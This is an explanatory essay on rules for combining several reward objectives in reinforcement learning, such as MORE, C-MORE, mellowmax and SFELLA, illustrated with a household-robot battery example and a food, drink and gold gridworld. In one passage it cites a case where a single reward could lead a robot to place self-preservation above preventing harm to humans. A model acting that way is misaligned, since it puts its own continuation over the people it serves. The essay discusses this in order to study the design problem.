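Choosing tolerances is still tedious. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that earlier methods for continuous actions need repeated tuning because their tolerances must match the scale of each reward. Their example is a car changing lanes, which must avoid collisions first, stay in lane second and regulate its speed third. Their algorithm computes a gradient for each objective, which is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters would improve that objective fastest. It then removes any part of a lower-priority gradient that would make a higher-priority objective worse.

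Suppose there are two parameters, and the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the speed gradient is (−1, 2). Following the speed gradient would reduce safety, so the algorithm projects it to (0, 2), which improves speed and leaves safety unchanged for a small enough step. Qiu and colleagues prove convergence and a minimum improvement per update, and report better and more stable results than two earlier methods. All their experiments use variants of one two-dimensional navigation task, so we can't yet say how the method would perform in traffic.

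### The objection to smooth rules

A smooth rule lets gains on some objectives offset losses on others, including further losses for the objective that is already worst off. An exponential rule requires large gains to offset those further losses, but it would still pick B over C and accept the lower battery reserve. If the objectives stand for people, modest gains for many of them could outweigh harm to the person who has least. Skalse and colleagues similarly object that a single reward could give a robot an incentive to break the order of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics by putting obedience or self-preservation above preventing harm to humans.

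A designer can make a smooth rule stricter. *Projection Optimization* (2025) recovers MaxMin-RLHF as the limiting case of a family of aggregation rules. Short of that limit, gains on other objectives can still offset some loss on the worst-off one.

Strict rules also allow some loss of reserve. A threshold of 3 lets the robot spend any charge above 3, and a tolerance of 0.25 lets it give up that much of the best available reserve. But the designer sets these allowances in advance, and they stay the same no matter how many more rooms the robot could clean by exceeding them. This is a strong argument for strict rules when the robot fails below a known level, such as the charge it needs to get back to its dock. Without such a level, it is hard to defend giving up 2.8 rooms for 0.2 units of reserve.

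## The case for exponential aggregation

Under exponential aggregation, the robot picks B. It accepts 0.2 units less charge than C offers and cleans nearly twice as many rooms, but it doesn't run the battery flat for the ten rooms of A. The rule gives each plan the score

S = −[exp(−βV₁) + exp(−βV₂) + …]

The designer chooses the sharpness β, a positive number. Setting it to 1 gives MORE, the version in Rolf's original paper, *The Need for MORE*. The three plans then score as follows:

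| Option | Battery term | Cleaning term | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 10) | 1.0000 | 0.00005 | −1.0000 |
| B (3, 6) | 0.0498 | 0.0025 | −0.0523 |
| C (3.2, 3.2) | 0.0408 | 0.0408 | −0.0815 |

A's empty battery adds a penalty of exp(0) = 1, about 19 times B's entire penalty. Cleaning can't make up for this, because even a perfectly clean house would only reduce the cleaning term to zero.

### Needs that can't replace one another

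Rolf proposed the rule as a model of need systems, such as an animal's hunger and thirst, and first tested it on an agent that had to balance food and drink. Under a weighted sum, enough food makes up for any lack of water. Al-Husaini and Rolf explain that MORE prevents this, since an agent can satisfy it only by achieving all its objectives in a balanced way. The least satisfied need gets the most weight, and the weight shifts as the agent's condition changes.

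*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) adds reasons that apply beyond bodily needs. If the objectives represent rival moral theories, nobody knows the right conversion rate between them, so it is prudent to avoid a very bad result on any of them. If they represent different people's preferences, balancing them is a form of fairness.

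They also prefer a smooth curve to a threshold because a designer may not know in advance where to put the threshold, and may want an objective's priority to fade gradually instead of disappearing at a set level. Strict maximin has no threshold, but they expect it to become too inflexible with dozens of objectives.

These arguments support functions with diminishing returns in general, including the square root, which also favours balance. The case for the exponential in particular depends on how it sets exchange rates between objectives and how closely it can approximate the minimum.

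### The soft-min behind the sum

A score of −0.0523 is hard to interpret. It becomes clearer if we ask what level, shared equally by all n objectives, would give the same S. That level is

m = −(1/β) ln[(exp(−βV₁) + … + exp(−βVₙ))/n]

For B at β = 1, m is about 3.64, so the robot is indifferent between B and a plan with values (3.64, 3.64). C offers 3.2 on each objective, and A is equivalent to a plan that offers only 0.69 on each. Whenever S rises, m rises too, so the two rank options identically. Unlike S, m is a soft-min of the values and is in the same units as them.

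Researchers have arrived at this formula in several ways. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, call it mellowmax and use it to combine the values of different actions, usually with the opposite sign so that higher values count more. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) uses the same logarithm of summed exponentials to smooth a rule that scores an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) applies the smoothed rule to reinforcement learning, where the ideal for each objective is the best value any policy could achieve on it.

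*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines a similarly named function, a soft version of maximin, that behaves differently. It averages the values using weights that shrink exponentially as a value rises. At a sharpness of 1, B scores 3.14 and C scores 3.2, so the robot would pick C. If B offered seven clean rooms instead of six, its score would fall to 3.07, because the smaller weight on the higher value lowers the average more than the increase raises it. An agent using this average could therefore turn down an improvement in one value that left the others unchanged. An agent using m never would, since raising any value shrinks that value's term and leaves the others alone.

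Asadi and Littman found a related problem when they used this type of weighted average to combine the values of actions. In a task with two states, a standard learning algorithm's estimates jumped between two solutions and never settled. Asadi and Littman prove that mellowmax can't change by more than the largest change in any of its inputs. So if every objective's estimated value is within 0.1 of its true value, m is also within 0.1 of its true value.

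### Between the average and the minimum

How far can m be from the lowest value? Call the lowest value L. The sum of exponentials contains the term exp(−βL), and no other term is larger, so the sum lies between exp(−βL) and n·exp(−βL). After division by n, it lies between exp(−βL)/n and exp(−βL). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/β reverses the order and gives

L ≤ m ≤ L + (ln n)/β

m equals the lower bound when all values are equal, as in C, and is close to the upper bound when one value is far below the rest. At β = 1, for example, A has an m of 0.69, which is almost exactly ln 2 above its lowest value of 0. *Few for Many* (2024) gives the corresponding bounds for the maximum.

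The bounds also show how large β must be for the rule to approximate maximin. To keep m within 0.1 of the minimum, β must be about 7 with two objectives and about 30 with twenty. As β goes to infinity, (ln n)/β goes to zero and m approaches the minimum.

At the other extreme, when β is close to zero, exp(−βV) is approximately 1 − βV, so the average of the exponentials is about 1 − βV̄, where V̄ is the average value. Since ln(1 − x) is close to −x for small x, m approaches V̄.

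Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, prove the same limits for a method of training models in which examples with large errors count for more. If each value is the negative of an error, their training loss is exactly −m. They also show that the loss equals the average error plus a penalty for unevenness. In terms of values, m is the average minus such a penalty. At β = 1, the penalty is about 4.31 for A, 0.86 for B and zero for C, which reduces their averages of 5, 4.5 and 3.2 to the values of m in the table's third row:

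| β | A | B | C | Robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 3.2 | A |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 4.39 | 3.2 | B |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.64 | 3.2 | B |
| 3 | 0.23 | 3.23 | 3.2 | B |
| 5 | 0.14 | 3.14 | 3.2 | C |

A scores highest when β is below about 0.044, B from there to about 3.47, and C above that. For small β, the penalty is approximately β/2 times the variance of the values, which is 25 for A and 2.25 for B. A therefore scores about 5 − 12.5β and B about 4.5 − 1.125β, and the two are equal at β ≈ 0.044.

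Near the upper crossover, B's six clean rooms contribute almost nothing to its penalty, so B's total is about exp(−3β) and C's is 2·exp(−3.2β). C has the smaller penalty when exp(0.2β) > 2, which means β exceeds (ln 2)/0.2 ≈ 3.47.

C loses to B at β = 1 largely because of the 2 in that formula. C has the higher minimum, but it has two low values, and both add to its total. Each of its terms (0.0408) is smaller than B's battery term (0.0498), though together they exceed B's total. C would beat B if its battery reserve stayed at 3.2 and its clean rooms rose to 4.5. Maximin does not account for how many other values are nearly as low as the minimum.

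B ranks first over a nearly eightyfold range of β, so a designer who wants this compromise doesn't have to set the sharpness precisely. With a different set of options, the range could be much narrower.

### How strongly the lowest value pulls

Many learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps, so they depend on how much a small gain on each objective would raise the score. A small gain on objective i raises S at a rate of β·exp(−βVᵢ). Its share of the total pull is

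exp(−βVᵢ) / [exp(−βV₁) + … + exp(−βVₙ)]

These shares add up to 1 and are also the slopes of m. At B with β = 1, the battery's share is 0.0498/0.0523, or 95%, and cleaning's is 5%. At A the battery's share is more than 99.99%, and at C each objective has half. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example of this dominance in which one exponential term is 1,000, the others are at most 1, and the sum is about 1,000.

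For small enough changes, the robot at B therefore behaves as if it used a weighted sum with a battery weight of 0.95. Yet a robot that kept this weight fixed would choose C over B, as the earlier table of weights showed. The exponential rule chooses B because its weights change with the outcome. As the robot moves from B toward C, cleaning gets worse and its weight grows from 0.05 to 0.5, so each further room lost counts for more.

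The ratio of two shares is the exchange rate. For small changes, one unit of objective i is worth

exp(β(Vⱼ − Vᵢ))

units of objective j. At B with β = 1, this is exp(3), or about 20 rooms per unit of charge. At C it is 1, and at A it is about 22,000.

These rates apply only to the first small part of a trade. A robot at B would give up only about 2.6 rooms, not 20, for a whole extra unit of charge, because the rate falls quickly as the robot gains charge and cleans fewer rooms.

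The rate at which exponential aggregation trades one objective for another depends only on the gap between their values. Among rules that sum a smooth function of each objective, only exponential and linear rules have this property, and the linear rule's rate is constant. One advantage is that adding the same amount to every value never changes the robot's choice. The designer has to decide how large an imbalance is tolerable, but not what overall level counts as good. The gap is meaningful only if the objectives, such as charge and cleanliness, are measured on comparable scales.

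The same property is a weakness if the designer believes an agent can have enough of something. With 103 units of charge and 106 clean rooms, the robot would still trade about 20 rooms for one unit of charge, as it would at B. Most owners would think a battery with 103 units needs no further protection. Under a sum of square roots, the robot would trade only about 1.01 rooms for one unit of charge at that point.

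The rule does work when only one objective has a surplus. In the case where the fixed weights failed, m at β = 1 is about 6.7 for the plan with 20 units of charge and 6 clean rooms, and about 1.7 for the plan with 24 units and 1 clean room, so the robot cleans.

The soft-min is also easier to learn than maximin because its slope changes smoothly, whereas maximin has a kink where two values are equal. With two objectives, the lower one's share of the weight in the soft-min's gradient falls gradually from 95% to 50% as the gap closes from 3/β to zero. A large β makes that transition more abrupt, and Li and colleagues prove that the curvature of their tilted loss eventually grows in proportion to the sharpness. Approximating maximin very closely therefore brings back most of its difficulty. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on the tilted loss took no more than two to three times as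 long as ordinary training.

### Plateaus, cliffs and floors

S is nearly flat when the battery reserve and the number of clean rooms are both high. It can never exceed zero, and it is about −0.00009 when both values are 10, so doubling them adds less than 0.0001. S falls steeply at low battery values because, at β = 1, each lost unit of charge multiplies the battery term by about 2.7. That term is 7.4 at a reserve of −2 and about 22,000 at −10.

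Smith and colleagues conclude from the ceiling at zero that MORE responds very little to changes in positive values. The size of S does change very little, but the robot still ranks a better plan above a good one, because the ranking depends only on which plan has the higher S. Moving from (10, 10) to (11, 11) barely changes S, but it raises m by a full unit. The flatness is a problem for an algorithm that follows the slope of S, which is nearly zero when all the values are high, but not for one that follows the slope of m.

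It can also cause numerical trouble. Standard double-precision numbers can't represent exp(1000), and exp(−1000) rounds to zero. Two plans with values of (1000, 1000) and (2000, 2000) would both score zero and appear equally good. Asadi and Littman avoid overflow by subtracting a constant from every value before applying the exponential and adding it back after taking the logarithm, which leaves the result unchanged. For the soft-min, the natural constant is the lowest value, because the largest exponential is then exactly 1.

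A contour on this landscape joins all the points with the same S. Contours are straight lines under a weighted sum and right-angled corners under maximin. Under the exponential rule they are rounded corners, and each has a floor for every objective. At β = 1, the contour through B consists of the points where the two terms add up to 0.0523. The battery term alone can't exceed this total, so the reserve must stay above

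−ln 0.0523 ≈ 2.95

If the reserve falls from 3 to 2.96, the robot needs about 7.7 clean rooms instead of 6 to be as well off as before. If it falls to 2.95, no number of clean rooms is enough. This partly answers the objection that smooth rules let gains on one objective compensate for losses on another, because under this rule no gain can compensate for a loss beyond a certain size.

The sharpness determines how much protection the floor provides. At β = 3, the floor for the contour through B is just below 3, close to the maximin floor. At β = 0.1, the floor is about −2.5, and a plan with an empty battery would match B if it produced 12.4 clean rooms.

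Each floor applies only to plans compared with B or with something equally good. If B and C became unavailable and A were the best plan left, the robot would choose A and drain its battery. The floor isn't a guaranteed minimum, so an owner who needs the robot to keep enough charge to reach its dock must specify that separately.

Because its contours are rounded, the exponential rule can also select compromises that no weighted sum can. For example, it picks (4, 4) over (0, 10) and (10, 0) once β is above about 0.08. Unlike maximin, it also prefers a plan with values (3.2, 5) to C at any finite sharpness. More generally, a Pareto-dominated option can never have the highest S.

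### An opponent who sets the weights

There is another way to arrive at m, which starts from doubt about the weights. Suppose that an opponent chooses the weights q₁, …, qₙ in a weighted average of the robot's values and wants to make the result as low as possible. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If the opponent could choose freely, all the weight would go on the lowest value, and the robot would face maximin. Instead, the opponent starts from equal weights and pays a cost for moving away from them:

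m = min over q of {q₁V₁ + … + qₙVₙ + (1/β)[q₁ ln(nq₁) + … + qₙ ln(nqₙ)]}

The expression in square brackets is the relative entropy between the chosen weights and equal weights. It is zero for equal weights and rises to ln n when all the weight is on one objective. For B at β = 1, the opponent's options include these:

| Weight on the battery | Weighted average | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 |
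| 0.80 | 3.60 | 0.19 | 3.79 |
| 0.95 | 3.15 | 0.49 | 3.64 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 3.69 |

The lowest total is at a battery weight of about 0.95, which is the battery's share of the pull at B. To see why this always happens, write q*ᵢ for objective i's share and Z for the sum of the exponentials. By definition q*ᵢ = exp(−βVᵢ)/Z, so Vᵢ = −(1/β) ln(q*ᵢZ). Substituting this for every value turns the expression in curly brackets into

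m + (1/β)[q₁ ln(q₁/q*₁) + … + qₙ ln(qₙ/q*ₙ)]

The second part is also a relative entropy, between the opponent's weights and the shares. It is never negative and is zero only when the weights equal the shares. The opponent therefore does best by choosing the shares as weights, which makes the total m.

The sharpness β determines how heavily the opponent is penalized for moving the weights away from equal. A large β makes the penalty small, so the result is close to the minimum, while a small β makes it large enough to keep the weights nearly equal and the result close to the average. The maximin algorithm of Park and colleagues also searches for the weights that are worst for the agent, but has no penalty for moving them.

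Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, derive the same trade-off for an agent facing an uncertain environment. Their weights are the probabilities of what the environment will do next, starting from the agent's own estimates. A cautious agent treats the environment as an opponent with limited ability to change those probabilities for the worse. The agent maximises its expected utility if the opponent has no such ability, and prepares for the worst case if the ability is unlimited.

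This gives a designer who is unsure about the weights a reason to use the exponential rule. The chosen plan has to do reasonably well under a range of weightings, and weightings count less the further they are from equality. But the argument assumes that equal weights are the natural starting point, which is a judgement about the objectives, and penalizing departures from equality differently would lead to a different rule. It also doesn't determine β, because it provides no independent way to tell how far the true weights might be from equal.

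### Priority for selected objectives

MORE treats all objectives alike, but a designer may care more about the battery than about the rooms. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021), in *Priority-objective reinforcement learning*, therefore added what they call a threshold constant. The resulting rule, C-MORE (conditional MORE), subtracts a constant cₖ from the value of each objective k before applying the exponential:

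S = −[exp(−(V₁ − c₁)) + exp(−(V₂ − c₂)) + …]

A positive constant creates an artificial deficit. With c = 5 on the battery, the robot treats a reserve of 3 as if it were −2. Since

exp(−(V − c)) = exp(c)·exp(−V)

subtracting c is exactly the same as multiplying the objective's term by a weight of exp(c). A constant of 5 multiplies the term by about 148. (At other sharpness levels the weight is exp(βc).)

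With c = 5 on the battery and 0 on cleaning, A scores −148.4, B scores −7.39 and C scores −6.09. The robot now picks C and gives up 2.8 clean rooms for 0.2 units of charge, the same trade that was hard to defend under maximin. It picks C whenever the battery constant is above about 1.45. A designer who adds a large constant as a precaution can therefore lose the compromise that made the exponential rule attractive.

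This weight makes a unit of charge worth 148 rooms only when the charge and the number of clean rooms are equal, whereas a weight of 148 in a weighted sum would do so at all values. When the charge is 5 higher, a unit of it is worth one room, and it is worth less as the gap grows. A robot with 20 units of charge and 6 clean rooms would therefore give up almost no cleaning for more charge.

In their later work on curiosity, Al-Husaini and Rolf set the constants to 5 for the agent's bodily needs and 0 for curiosity. They explain that the agent must build up and maintain a value of 5 on an objective with a constant of 5 before the others become equally important. This is exactly true only when the other objectives are at zero. If the robot has 6 clean rooms, the battery becomes equally important at a reserve of 11. The constant therefore sets how far one objective must be ahead of the others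 before they matter equally, whereas a true threshold would stay at 5 no matter how many rooms were clean.

The constants let a designer reach any compromise on the Pareto front, at least when the number of options is finite. To select an option, the designer sets each constant to that option's value on the corresponding objective. Every term for the chosen option is then exp(0) = 1, so its penalty is n. Any other option on the front with different values must be worse on at least one objective, and with a large enough β, that objective's term alone exceeds n.

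Suppose the options are (0, 10), (10, 0), (4, 4) and (1, 7). Without constants, the robot picks (4, 4) at β = 1. With constants of 1 and 7, the penalty is 2 for (1, 7), about 2.8 for (0, 10), about 20 for (4, 4) and about 1,100 for (10, 0), so the robot picks (1, 7), which no weighted sum could select. The smooth Tchebycheff rule uses constants in the same way. With equal preference weights, it is C-MORE with each constant set to the best value the agent could achieve on that objective, so the robot balances how far each objective falls short of its own best.

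## The case for exponential losses and logarithmic gains

The exponential rule can protect a well-charged battery as strictly as a nearly empty one. With 103 units of charge, 106 clean rooms and a sharpness of 1, the household robot rejects any plan that lowers the charge to 102.9, even one that cleans a million more rooms.

Smith and colleagues object to MORE because its curve flattens as an objective's value rises, so gains hardly count once the objective is comfortably positive. They expect an agent using this curve to usually ignore any objective that never falls below zero. The problem arises when a gain on that objective requires a loss on one with a lower value, where the curve is steeper.

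Lowering the sharpness, β, would weaken the effect, but it would also weaken the penalty on losses. With β = 1, a fall from 0 to −3 makes an objective's penalty about 20 times as large. With β = 0.1, the same fall increases the penalty by only 35%. β controls both how steeply the penalty grows with losses and how soon gains are discounted. Smith and colleagues separate the two by using a different curve on each side of zero.

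Under their design principles, the rule should be loss-averse, so that the lowest value matters most, but it should also respond to gains, because an agent that only avoided harm would have no practical use. It should balance outcomes across objectives and work with many of them. It should accept positive and negative values on every objective and give priority to any that becomes strongly negative, so that the designer needn't choose a protected objective in advance. It should also preserve the sign of each value, because an agent has to judge whether an action is better than doing nothing. MORE as written fails the sign requirement, since it scores a value of zero as −1. Adding 1 to each term corrects this without changing any ranking, so the serious complaint is the one about gains.

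### The split curve

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, introduced the curve they call SFELLA:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) if x ≤ 0

The agent applies f to the value of each objective and adds the results. The two pieces join smoothly. Both equal 0 at x = 0. Their slopes are 1/(x + 1) and exp(−x), which both equal 1 at that point, and their second derivatives are −1/(x + 1)² and −exp(−x), which both equal −1. The curve therefore has no kink at zero and no jump in curvature. (The third derivatives do differ: 2 for the logarithm and 1 for the exponential.)

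Because the pieces match so closely, SFELLA and the exponential curve are hard to tell apart near zero. They separate only at larger positive values:

| Value | Exponential curve plus 1 | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −19.09 | −19.09 |
| −1 | −1.72 | −1.72 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 4.62 |

If an agent's two objectives have values of 1 and 9, the exponential rule gives a small gain on the lower objective exp(8), or about 2,981, times as much weight as the same gain on the higher one. Under the logarithm, the slopes are 1/2 and 1/10, so the gain on the lower objective gets 5 times as much weight. For a gain of a whole unit, the ratio is still 2,981 under the exponential but only about 4.3 under the logarithm. Both rules favour the lower objective, but the higher one keeps a real influence only under the logarithm.

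When all values are positive, SFELLA has a simple interpretation. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the rule ranks options by

(1 + V₁)(1 + V₂)…

Option A scores 1 × 11 = 11, B scores 4 × 7 = 28, and C scores 4.2 × 4.2 = 17.64, so the robot picks B. One unit of objective i is worth (1 + Vⱼ)/(1 + Vᵢ) units of objective j. At B, a small gain in charge is worth 1.75 rooms per unit, compared with about 20 under the exponential rule. At 103 units of charge and 106 rooms, the rate is about 1.03, so the plan that lowers the charge to 102.9 becomes acceptable if it cleans just over a tenth of a room more. The robot still cleans instead of topping up an ample battery, because 20 units of charge and 6 rooms score 147, while 24 units and 1 room score 50.

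The price of this flexibility is a weaker floor. Under the exponential rule, no plan with a reserve below about 2.95 can match B. Under SFELLA, a plan with an empty battery matches B if it cleans 27 rooms. Below zero, the required number grows extremely fast:

| Battery reserve | Clean rooms needed to match B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| −1 | 155 |
| −2 | about 16,700 |
| −3 | about 5.4 billion |

A large enough gain can compensate for any loss, but as the loss grows, the gain required soon exceeds what is achievable. In a house with 50 rooms, no plan with a reserve below about −0.47 can match B. This limit comes from the number of rooms, so there would be no such limit if the gains were in an objective with no natural maximum, such as money.

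### ELA, LELA and SEBA

Smith and colleagues proposed three other curves. One of them, exponential loss aversion (ELA), applies 1 − exp(−x) to all values, which is MORE with 1 added to each term. In a supplementary test, agents using ELA and MORE behaved identically, as the algebra implies.

Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA) adds the value itself to ELA:

f(x) = x + 1 − exp(−x)

Its slope is 2 at zero and approaches 1 for large values, so further gains always raise the score. For an agent with values of 1 and 9, a small gain on the lower objective counts only about 1.4 times as much as the same gain on the higher one. LELA therefore behaves much like a plain sum once values are positive. It scores A at 11.00, B at 10.95 and C at 8.32, so the robot chooses A and drains its battery again.

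Squared error based alignment (SEBA) counts a performance objective in proportion to its value. An alignment objective, which measures violations and is never above zero, contributes −x², where x is its value. If every broken vase lowers the alignment value by 1, the first vase subtracts 1 from the total score, the second 3 and the third 5. However, SEBA penalizes violations smaller than 1 only lightly. A value of −0.1 subtracts 0.01, compared with about 0.105 under SFELLA. SEBA also requires the designer to sort the objectives into two groups, which the other curves do not.

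### Food, drink and gold

Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with MORE in Rolf's original feeding task. They chose SFELLA because it had performed best overall in their earlier tests, in which agents carried bottles, opened doors and pushed boxes. The feeding task has a food tile and a drink tile with an empty tile between them. At each step the agent moves or stays, and each tile changes the agent's food and drink rewards. A second version adds a gold tile; unlike food and drink, gold never drains away.

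| Tile | Food | Drink | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +0.1 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Drink | −0.018 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Middle | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0 |
| Gold | −0.018 | −0.09 | +0.1 at first |

Eating lowers the agent's drink level much faster than drinking restores it. Ignoring the small losses on the middle tile, a good policy has to take at least 4.5 steps on drink for each step on food to keep drink from falling, and at most about 5.6 to keep food from falling.

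The agents learned by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9, and their state included a record of past rewards on each objective. Each agent had 100 independent runs of 20,000 steps. Behaviour settled after about 10,000 steps, and Smith and colleagues measured the last 5,000.

An agent using a plain sum ended up staying at one resource, which avoided the loss from crossing the middle. A step on a food tile adds 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 to the sum, a step on a drink tile adds 0.002, and a step in the middle subtracts 0.002. Staying on food is therefore the best plan under the sum, although the agent would lose 450 units of drink over 5,000 steps.

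The agents using the two curved rules found nearly the same compromise. The MORE agent spent 56.3% of its time on drink, 10.6% on food and 33.1% in the middle. The SFELLA agent spent 56.9%, 10.8% and 32.3%. Both averaged about 5.3 steps on drink per step on food, inside the sustainable range. None of the differences in time was statistically significant. The SFELLA agent collected significantly more food, 0.98 units against 0.55, but the difference amounts to about four extra steps on the food tile.

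Adding gold at 0.1 per step, the same reward as for food, did not produce the advantage Smith and colleagues expected. Both agents visited the gold tile about four times in 5,000 steps. The SFELLA agent spent slightly more time on food and drink and less in the middle, and it again gained more food.

Under either rule, gold gives too little benefit to justify losing 0.018 food and 0.09 drink with each step on its tile. Replacing both takes about 5 steps on the food tile and 28 on the drink tile, because each of those tiles drains the other resource. The gold values are also too small for the two curves to differ much. An agent that stayed on the gold tile forever would have a gold value of 0.1 × 10 = 1, which scores 0.69 under SFELLA and 0.63 under ELA.

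Smith and colleagues then doubled the gold reward repeatedly, up to 1.6 per step, with 10 runs at each level instead of 100. From 0.2 upward, the SFELLA agent collected substantially more gold. At 1.6, it spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile, collecting about 413 units of gold, while the MORE agent spent 40 steps there and collected 64.

They describe the loss as small, about 2 units of food and drink for every 1,000 steps. But given the tile rewards, an agent that replaced all the food and drink it used could spend at most about 3% of its time on gold, even if it never had to cross the middle tile. The SFELLA agent spent 5.2% of its time on gold and the MORE agent 0.8%, so the SFELLA agent got its extra gold by running a permanent deficit in food and drink. The deficit was harmless in this task because nothing happens to an agent whose food runs out, but an animal could not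 sustain it.

### Fewer visits for higher pay

The MORE agent's visits to the gold tile peaked when gold was worth between 0.2 and 0.4, and fell when it was worth more. A simplified model shows why. Suppose each visit brings g units of gold and costs a fixed amount k on the other objectives. After n visits, the agent has gn units. The rate at which a further visit adds to its score is

g·exp(−gn) under the exponential

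g/(1 + gn) under the logarithm

The agent stops when this benefit falls to k. Solving for n gives ln(g/k)/g visits under the exponential and 1/k − 1/g under the logarithm. Setting k to 0.1, so that gold is only just not worth visiting at its original price, gives these numbers:

| Gold per visit | Visits, exponential | Visits, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
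| 0.8 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| 1.6 | 1.7 | 9.4 |

These are not predictions of the real agent's visit counts, because that agent plans ahead and gives up two resources. But the model reproduces the pattern Smith and colleagues observed, including the nearly flat stretch for SFELLA between 0.8 and 1.6. A higher reward makes each visit more productive, but the agent also needs fewer visits to reach the point where more gold adds little utility. Under the exponential, the second effect is larger once the gold already collected exceeds 1. Similarly, a worker who wants a fixed income works fewer hours when the hourly rate rises.

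Smith and colleagues suspect that SFELLA's visits would also decline if gold were worth even more, but they leave this for further research. In the simplified model, visits never decline as gold's value rises, because g/(1 + gn) increases with g for any number of visits. This remains true if each visit has a larger penalty than the last.

They also propose that MORE wastes time by pushing the agent toward equal balance at every moment. This makes the agent cross the middle more often, much as a person loses time by switching tasks. SFELLA allows a temporary imbalance and can reach a fairer result over a longer period. When gold was worth 1.6, the MORE agent spent 1,855 of 5,000 steps in the middle, compared with 1,620 for the SFELLA agent. When gold was worth 0.1, the gap was clear but small, at 1.9 percentage points.

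Crossing can't account for all the time in the middle, though. In the task without gold, a trip from drink to food and back passes through the middle twice, so the MORE agent's 10.6% of steps on food required at most 21.2% in the middle, but it spent 33.1% there. It must have spent the rest of that time waiting or turning back, and the SFELLA agent did nearly as much of this. Counting the trips between tiles would test the explanation more directly.

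### When surplus should count for little

Whether 40 visits or 258 is the better result depends on what the gold is for. Al-Husaini and Rolf present the flat part of MORE's curve as an advantage because an agent that has made up its deficits avoids seeking large values on one objective at the expense of another. Gold doesn't relieve thirst, and a drone with a flat battery gains nothing from having explored more territory. If the objectives are needs of this kind, the agent is right to ignore most of a surplus.

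The flat curve also limits the damage from a badly chosen reward. If the designer meant to make gold worth 0.1 but entered 1.6, the MORE agent would spend less than 1% of its time on gold, while the SFELLA agent would start running down its food and drink. In their earlier experiments on priorities, Al-Husaini and Rolf found that MORE with threshold constants performed adequately in every case they tested, whereas three other methods, including the weighted sum, depended strongly on the exact reward values. They did not test SFELLA, so the finding is better evidence for the exponential rule over older methods than over the logarithm.

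A designer who wants more gold can give it a constant under C-MORE, but has to know roughly how much is enough. SFELLA suits a designer who doesn't have that figure and wants each extra unit of gold to add value, but less than the one before.

Neither curve can represent having too much of something, because both rise at every value. In a 2025 account, Roland Pihlakas, one of SFELLA's inventors, proposes treating bounded needs and unbounded goals differently. Bounded needs, such as warmth or food, have a target range, and the agent loses score on either side of it. This is homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature steady. Unbounded goals, such as money, have diminishing returns, for example through a logarithm. The two differ partly in whether they can be stored. People can save money long before they spend it, but they can't store up summer warmth for winter, so an agent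 has to keep meeting the need for warmth.

For a bounded need, the score can be the negative squared distance from a target t:

f(x) = −(x − t)²

If the target is 20 degrees, a room at 19 or 21 degrees gets a penalty of 1, and a room at 16 or 24 degrees gets a penalty of 16. SEBA can already handle such a target if the designer uses the distance from it as the alignment measure. Pihlakas's later proposal differs mainly in giving the other objectives diminishing returns instead of the linear returns they have in SEBA.

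This division would settle part of the dispute over gold. Food and drink would have target ranges, so neither a shortage nor endless stockpiling would score well, while the score for gold would grow logarithmically. The designer would have to classify each objective and choose the targets, and Pihlakas warns that a wrong target can lead an agent to harm what it is supposed to protect. For example, an agent given a target of 30 degrees would overheat the room, because its score would keep rising until the room reached that temperature.

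He also sees a danger in applying exponential penalties to debts. If the agent's money falls to −3, SFELLA's curve gives a penalty of about 19, more than the penalty of 16 for a room four degrees too cold. An agent might then let the room get cold to pay off the debt. Pihlakas and colleagues have since tested whether language models respect target ranges, but the results don't affect the choice between curves.

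### How much the exact curve matters

The robot picks B under the exponential rule at a sharpness of 1, under SFELLA, and under a sum of square roots. Malerba and Mannion (2021), in *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, point out that different utility functions may share the same optimal policy, but it is difficult to determine when they do. Comparing the agents' scores doesn't help, because each function defines its own measure of success. For example, B has an exponential score of −0.05 and a logarithmic score of 3.3.

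One comparison is designed around a gathering game on an 8-by-8 grid with three red, three green and two yellow items, where a second agent competes for the red ones. The functions compared include a weighted sum, a rule that counts items only once the agent has enough of them, and a rule that stops counting them beyond a set number. The last rule resembles MORE's indifference to surplus, but with a hard cutoff. Because the functions have no common score, a fair comparison has to look at behaviour, such as how many items of each colour an agent collects or how many steps it spends on a gold tile.

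*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) gives a mathematical result for a family of rules called power means:

Mₚ = [(x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p)

At p = 1, the power mean is the average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks options by the product of their x's, and as p goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. If each x is a value plus 1, SFELLA ranks options with positive values in the same order as the geometric mean. The exponential rule is not a power mean.

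The result limits how fast the best achievable score can grow as p rises. If κ is the ratio of the largest possible x to the smallest, the logarithm of that score grows by at most κ ln κ per unit of p. When κ is 2, raising p by 0.1 can raise the best score by at most about 15%. A policy's score never falls as p rises, so a policy chosen for the lower p will also be near the best at the higher one. Small errors in p therefore matter little when κ is this low.

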